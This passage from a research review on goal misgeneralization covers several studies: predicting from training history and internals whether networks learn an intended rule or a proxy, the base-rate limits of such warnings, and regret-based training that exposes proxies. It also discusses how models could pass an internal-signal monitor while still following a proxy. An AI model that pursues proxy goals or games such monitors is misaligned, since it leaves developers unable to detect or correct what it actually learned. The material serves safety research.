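At the start of the second stage, a red ring is already worth 1 because it is red, so training has to add only 4. The ring shape gets 3.2 of that, compared with 4 if the agent had trained only on red rings. The agent still prefers a blue cross to a blue ring, although its latest training rewarded rings. The predicted odds of cross over ring are e^(4 − 3.2), so when the agent reaches one of them, it is the cross about 69% of the time.

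The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted its 57 parameters to the behaviour of 298 agents, including some that had trained with distracting objects in the maze. The table compares it with alternatives. The error is the KL divergence between the predicted and observed frequencies of reaching the first object, the second, or neither.

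| Predictor | Error on all agents | Error on held-out training histories |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.155 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 |
| Gives each outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Feature values fitted separately to each agent's behaviour | 0.125 | – |

The last row shows the lowest error possible for any predictor that adds up feature values, and computing it requires testing the agent itself. The full model comes close to that error using only the training history, and does almost as well on histories it was not fitted to. Including the earlier stage lowers the error a lot, while the order of the stages adds little.

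The model also identified which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of the cases with a clear preference. When Brown and Young left out the outcome of reaching neither object and rescaled the other two, the figure was 79.0%. Both percentages come from the data they used to fit the model. In a harder test, they fitted it only to agents with one training stage and predicted the behaviour of agents with two. The error was 0.185, about half the error from giving each outcome the same probability.

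An agent's goal in new situations can therefore be fairly predictable from its training, but fitting the predictor took about 82,000 measurements of agents' choices in new environments. All the agents were convolutional networks trained by the same method in similar mazes, with one random seed for each training history.

The order of salience may not carry over to other systems. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than colour, but the image classifiers that Scimeca and colleagues trained, including a convolutional one, relied on colour first.

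## What would a usable warning before deployment need?

The closest result so far to a working warning comes from small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 of these networks on data that two rules explain equally well. They then tried to predict which rule each network would follow on strings where the rules disagree, using only how it processed in-distribution strings.

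### Counting or nesting parentheses

Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones at any point from left to right. The string `(())` passes both rules, while `)(` passes only the counting rule. In the training data, every valid string passed both rules and every invalid string failed both, so strings like `)(` never appeared.

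The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in weight decay, number of attention heads and random seed. All of them got at least 99% of new in-distribution strings right. On 1,000 distinguishing strings, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, close to what the nesting rule requires. Another 18 accepted a distinguishing string only if it began with an opening parenthesis. Nobody had planned for this third rule, and an ordinary test on in-distribution strings could not have revealed it, because these networks did not follow it on those strings.

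An attention head is a part of a transformer that gives a weight to each input position and draws information from the positions in proportion to those weights. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end of each string, where the network gives its answer. They called a position a violation if closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones up to that point. They counted a head as hierarchical if a threshold on its weights separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the in-distribution strings that contained both. Finding such heads requires no labels or distinguishing strings, so this is a training-only signal for the network under inspection.

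Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the distinguishing strings. But 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head. If the designers wanted the nesting rule and treated a missing head as a warning, they would get false alarms for nearly a third of the networks that had mostly learned it.

Li and colleagues also tested the predictor on networks they had not used to fit it. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5. For the second column, they fitted the predictor only on networks whose combination of depth and weight decay differed from that of the test networks.

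| Information used | Familiar settings | Unseen settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who keeps training the same kind of network would therefore do better to rely on its settings and ignore its internals. The internals become useful when the settings are new, but with a score of 0.73, the ranking is still wrong for about one pair in four.

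The settings predict badly outside the range already tested because a setting's effect can reverse with network depth. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting, but one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to learn counting. Norms were also fragile under changes of optimizer and learning rate.

In 2023, Murty and colleagues found a similar effect of depth in transformers trained on language tasks. Networks of intermediate depth were the most likely to learn a hierarchical rule, often long after in-distribution accuracy had levelled off. They compared weight norm, attention sparsity and a measure of how tree-like a network's computation is. Of the three, the tree measure identified the best depth. Computing it requires running the network on ordinary sentences, but a developer would need to already think the right rule is tree-shaped to choose this measure.

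This late change of rule, called structural grokking, also means that a warning computed when in-distribution accuracy levels off may describe a rule that the network later stops using. Many of the nesting networks that Li and colleagues trained reached their final rule long after they had learned the training distribution.

### Forming questions

The second test used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. A model that follows the hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, so it turns "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" into "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that follows the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary was always the main verb's auxiliary. The models had the same architecture and settings and differed essentially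 only in their random seed.

Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of in-distribution sentences. They found such a head in 59 models. Their reported precision and recall imply roughly the following counts.

| | Mostly hierarchical rule | Mostly linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has the head | 45 | 14 |
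| Lacks the head | 8 | 12 |

If the designers wanted the hierarchical rule, treating a missing head as a warning would catch 12 of the 26 models that learned the proxy and wrongly flag 8 of the other 53. The AUROC was 0.76, and differences in training settings can't explain the signal, but the warning would miss more than half of the models that learned the proxy.

A warning calibrated on models that share one dataset could also fail when the dataset changes, even if the architecture stays the same. Earlier studies of such tasks attributed hierarchical rules to the architecture or the training objective, but *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), whose training procedure Li and colleagues followed, emphasizes the data.

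### A head that predicts a rule and works against it

Some of the heads that predict nesting make a network worse at it. To test what the heads do, Li and colleagues forced every head in the parentheses networks to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The effect depended on the type of hierarchical head:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always favour violations. Networks with such heads on the distinguishing strings rejected fewer of those strings after the change, so the heads had been supporting the nesting rule.
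- **Sign-matching heads** favour violations if the last position is itself a violation, and otherwise favour the other positions. Networks with these heads rejected more of the distinguishing strings after the change, so the heads had been suppressing the rule they predict.

The sign-matching type was much more common. Li and colleagues suggest that these heads are side effects of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In the question task, the same kind of intervention changed the models' behaviour by less than one percentage point, so the predictive heads did not noticeably support or suppress the rule in that task.

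A warning can work without identifying a cause, but this result limits how a developer can act on it. Removing the sign-matching heads because they look suspicious, or adding them because they look reassuring, would change the behaviour in the wrong direction. Testing the heads on in-distribution data wouldn't reveal the problem. Evening out their attention lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and the effects in and out of distribution were weakly correlated, at 0.24.

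In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability can complement behavioural tests in evaluating models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They compare four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards, with attention analysis failing every one. But the parentheses and question experiments are evidence that attention can be predictive, at least in small networks where researchers have checked it against known behaviour.

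### Predicting the errors of a language model

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether individual answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, were right. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a description of how a correct answer should come about. For the question of whether an item costs between two amounts, the model should check the price against the lower limit, check it against the upper limit, and answer yes if it passes both. The method then has three steps:

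1. Find the part of the model's internal state that carries each intermediate result. To do this, the researchers swap candidate parts between pairs of familiar inputs and check that the answer changes as the description predicts.
2. Run the model on a new input and copy the relevant part of its internal state into runs on familiar inputs that the model answered correctly.
3. Measure how often the resulting answers agree with the description. If they usually do, predict that the answer to the new input is right.

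The table compares this method with the model's own confidence and with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the internal state at the end of the prompt. The scores are again AUROCs, this time for separating right answers from wrong ones. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, the table shows the best variant of each.

| Task and change to the input | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
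|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, unfamiliar currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Identifying a person in a sentence, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following instructions, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best in eight of Huang and colleagues' ten out-of-distribution tests. Its advantage was smaller on the multiple-choice exam, where they understood how the model handles the format but not how it answers questions about law or algebra.

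These changes alter only the background, not the correct rule, so the tests resemble cases of lost competence more than goal misgeneralization. The method also needs the new input itself, so it could stop a deployed model from acting on a doubtful answer, but it can't assess the model before anyone knows what inputs will arrive. If the researchers' description fits both a proxy and the intended rule, a model that consistently follows the proxy will pass.

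Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) score whole networks in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* They extract the circuit the network uses for each class, such as dogs or horses, and compare the circuits across domains, such as photographs and sketches. The Circuit Alignment Score is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average for different classes. With two classes, if the same-class similarities are 0.9 and 0.8 and the different-class similarities are 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60.

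Across 48 image classifiers that differed in architecture, training objective and regularization, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on held-out domains of PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The best of three older methods, which compare activations instead of circuits, reached 0.58. The score also did far better than norms and sharpness have done on similar benchmarks.

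Banerjee and colleagues describe the score as needing no data or labels from the target domain. Its definition still averages over a sample of domains, and their guarantee that it ranks networks correctly depends on how many there are. If two networks' true scores differ by m, and the difference has a standard deviation of s across domains, the probability of ranking them wrongly from M domains is at most

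s² / (M · m²)

With m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, this limit is 10% for 40 domains but 100% for 4, the number in PACS. The guarantee that this ranking matches accuracy also assumes that more accurate networks have higher scores. Banerjee and colleagues support this assumption with experiments and a proof for the limiting case of perfect accuracy.

The score predicts accuracy but doesn't identify which rule the network learned. If a proxy works in every sampled domain, a network can use the same circuits for it in all of them and still score well. The table compares what the four methods need.

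| Method | Inputs for the model being judged | What someone must supply beforehand | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads (Li and colleagues) | In-distribution inputs | Candidate rules, other models whose rule is known | Which rule the model follows |
| Tree measure (Murty and colleagues) | In-distribution sentences | The idea that the rule is tree-shaped | Which depth generalizes best |
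| Counterfactual simulation (Huang and colleagues) | The new input itself | A description of the correct mechanism, correctly answered examples, pairs of inputs | Whether one answer is right |
| Circuit alignment (Banerjee and colleagues) | Inputs from several domains | A way of extracting circuits | Which models are more accurate elsewhere |

### What calibration requires

A measurement from inside a network can serve as a warning only after someone has learned which rule it accompanies. That takes a list of candidate rules, because researchers can't label a network as a nester or a counter without having thought of both. Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imagined translation model whose training data includes male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active for every male doctor could represent "doctor" or "male". Only the first would mean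 that the model infers gender from profession, but the training data can't distinguish the two. Even with a complete list of rules, the designers would have to say which one they intended, because the signal can't show that.

The list can also be too short. A warning calibrated only on counting and nesting would have classified the 18 networks with the unexpected third rule as one or the other. General attention statistics can be computed without specifying a rule, but the classifier that uses them must still be trained on labelled networks.

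Calibration also requires a population of models whose behaviour is known on inputs that distinguish the intended rule from the proxy. The parentheses networks had at most 153,000 weights, and training all of them took only around 25 hours on one modern GPU. The maze agents needed more testing, because Brown and Young used roughly 82,000 measurements of 100 episodes each, which is more than eight million episodes. No developer can train hundreds of copies of a leading language model, so calibration would have to come from smaller or older models.

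We mostly don't know whether such a warning would transfer to new settings. Brown and Young found some transfer within their mazes, where a predictor fitted to agents trained without distracting objects also worked for agents trained with them. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, accuracy fell under new training settings, and the parentheses and question tasks required different definitions of the predictive head. Li and colleagues expect larger models to be harder still, because individual heads matter less in them. Lee and colleagues describe a related failure in sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features. A feature for refusing requests, found using text in chat format, did not generalize to ordinary web text.

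Finally, the warning must keep working when developers act on it. If they add a training term that rewards hierarchical heads, a network might develop those heads with little loss of accuracy and still count parentheses, since changing the attention patterns barely affected in-distribution accuracy. Li and colleagues did not test this. It would be safer to keep the signal out of training and use it only to judge finished models.

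If developers retrain until a model passes, they can end up selecting one that the warning missed. Suppose the training data makes every run learn the proxy, as in CoinRun, and the warning misses 10% of such models. If its mistakes are independent between runs, the chance that at least one of ten models passes despite having learned the proxy is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Developers would have to record how many runs they tried and treat repeated warnings as evidence about the training data.

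### Most warnings can be false even if the test is good

The share of models that misgeneralize matters as much as the accuracy of the warning. Suppose that 5% of models misgeneralize, and that the warning is right for 90% of those models and 90% of the others. Among 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misgeneralizes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
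| Generalizes as intended | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 flagged models, 45, or about 32%, would have actually misgeneralized. That share would fall to about 8% if 1% of all models misgeneralized, and rise to 90% if half did. No one has measured how many deployed systems misgeneralize, and the rate probably varies a lot between kinds of training. If 5% of models misgeneralized and the warning had the error rates from the question-forming models, only about 14% of flagged models would be real cases.

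If the share of misgeneralizing models is the original 5%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5% for 90% of flagged models to be real cases. Requiring two warnings would help if their errors were independent. Among 1,000 models, two such tests that are each right 90% of the time would together flag about 40 misgeneralizing models and 10 others, so around 81% of flagged models would be real cases. However, signals computed from the same weights are unlikely to have independent errors.

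Low base rates make calibration harder too. To find 20 misgeneralizing models when 5% misgeneralize, researchers would have to train and test about 400. If the warning flagged 18 of the 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

A warning that is right 32% of the time is still useful, because the probability of misgeneralization rises from 5% to 32% for a flagged model and falls to about 0.6% for an unflagged one. Discarding every flagged model would throw away about two good models for each bad one, which makes sense if deploying a bad model is more than twice as harmful as discarding a good one. Usually it would be better to test the flagged models further, which requires finding inputs on which the intended rule and the proxy give different outputs.

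### Searching for distinguishing situations instead

If developers can generate such inputs, they can train on them directly. The method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied needs no list of proxies and no calibrated signal. It relies on the agent's regret in each level, its shortfall from the best achievable return. Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy π whose regret is smallest in the level θ where it does worst:

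minimize over π: the maximum over θ of [ best return in θ − return of π in θ ]

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99, so ordinary training gives it little incentive to change. An adversary that chooses high-regret levels would give this mouse only levels with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is 1. The mouse can then reduce its regret only by learning to go to the cheese.

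Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective rules out goal misgeneralization. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level and so has zero regret in each. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has at most ε regret in every level, whatever mixture of those levels occurs in deployment. Regret matters here because an adversary that minimized the agent's return could waste training on levels where no agent can do well.

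The proof covers an ideal method that approximately reaches the optimum. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives a related guarantee that the agent can solve every solvable level, but only if the rewards meet certain conditions and the agent and adversary reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Practical training may not reach that equilibrium.

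The experiments used three grid worlds, in which proxies were going to the corner, going to a dish that usually held the cheese, and collecting more keys than the agent needed to open chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and compared three ways of choosing levels:

- **Domain randomization** draws new levels from the fixed distribution.
- **Prioritized level replay** saves levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly.
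- **ACCEL** also makes small random edits to saved levels, which can produce more levels of the same kind.

Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy until the share of distinguishing levels reached about 10% in the corner and key tasks and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, agents trained with each of the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. This was usually because the adversaries chose distinguishing levels far more often than random selection would have.

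Their success depended on how regret was estimated. When a graph algorithm calculated the best possible return in each level, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested. The realistic version instead used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level, which can hide important failures. If the best possible return is 3 but an agent that pursues keys has never got more than 1 and now averages 0.9, its estimated regret is 0.1 instead of 2.1. In the key task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization.

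The search also has to be able to reach distinguishing levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so the method failed when training began with none. When the researchers allowed edits that could, the mouse could learn the intended goal even from that starting point. Allowing them meant making the cheese's position editable, which doesn't require anyone to suspect that the mouse is heading for the corner.

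The method therefore requires developers to generate levels where the intended rule and the proxy lead to different behaviour, and to reward the right behaviour in them, instead of knowing the proxy in advance. In the mouse-and-cheese game, a simulator makes both possible. Developers can't safely assume they can do either for a model whose work people can't check, or whose deployment they can't simulate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in the rare situations where the rule and the proxy differ.

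Where simulation is possible, an internal warning can narrow down what to test. The wall-following agent in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* is a small example. Its policy was readable and suggested a test with the goal and the lava moved, and the agent got stuck in that test. When a warning leads to a test like this, a high rate of false alarms is tolerable because checking each one takes only a few extra episodes.
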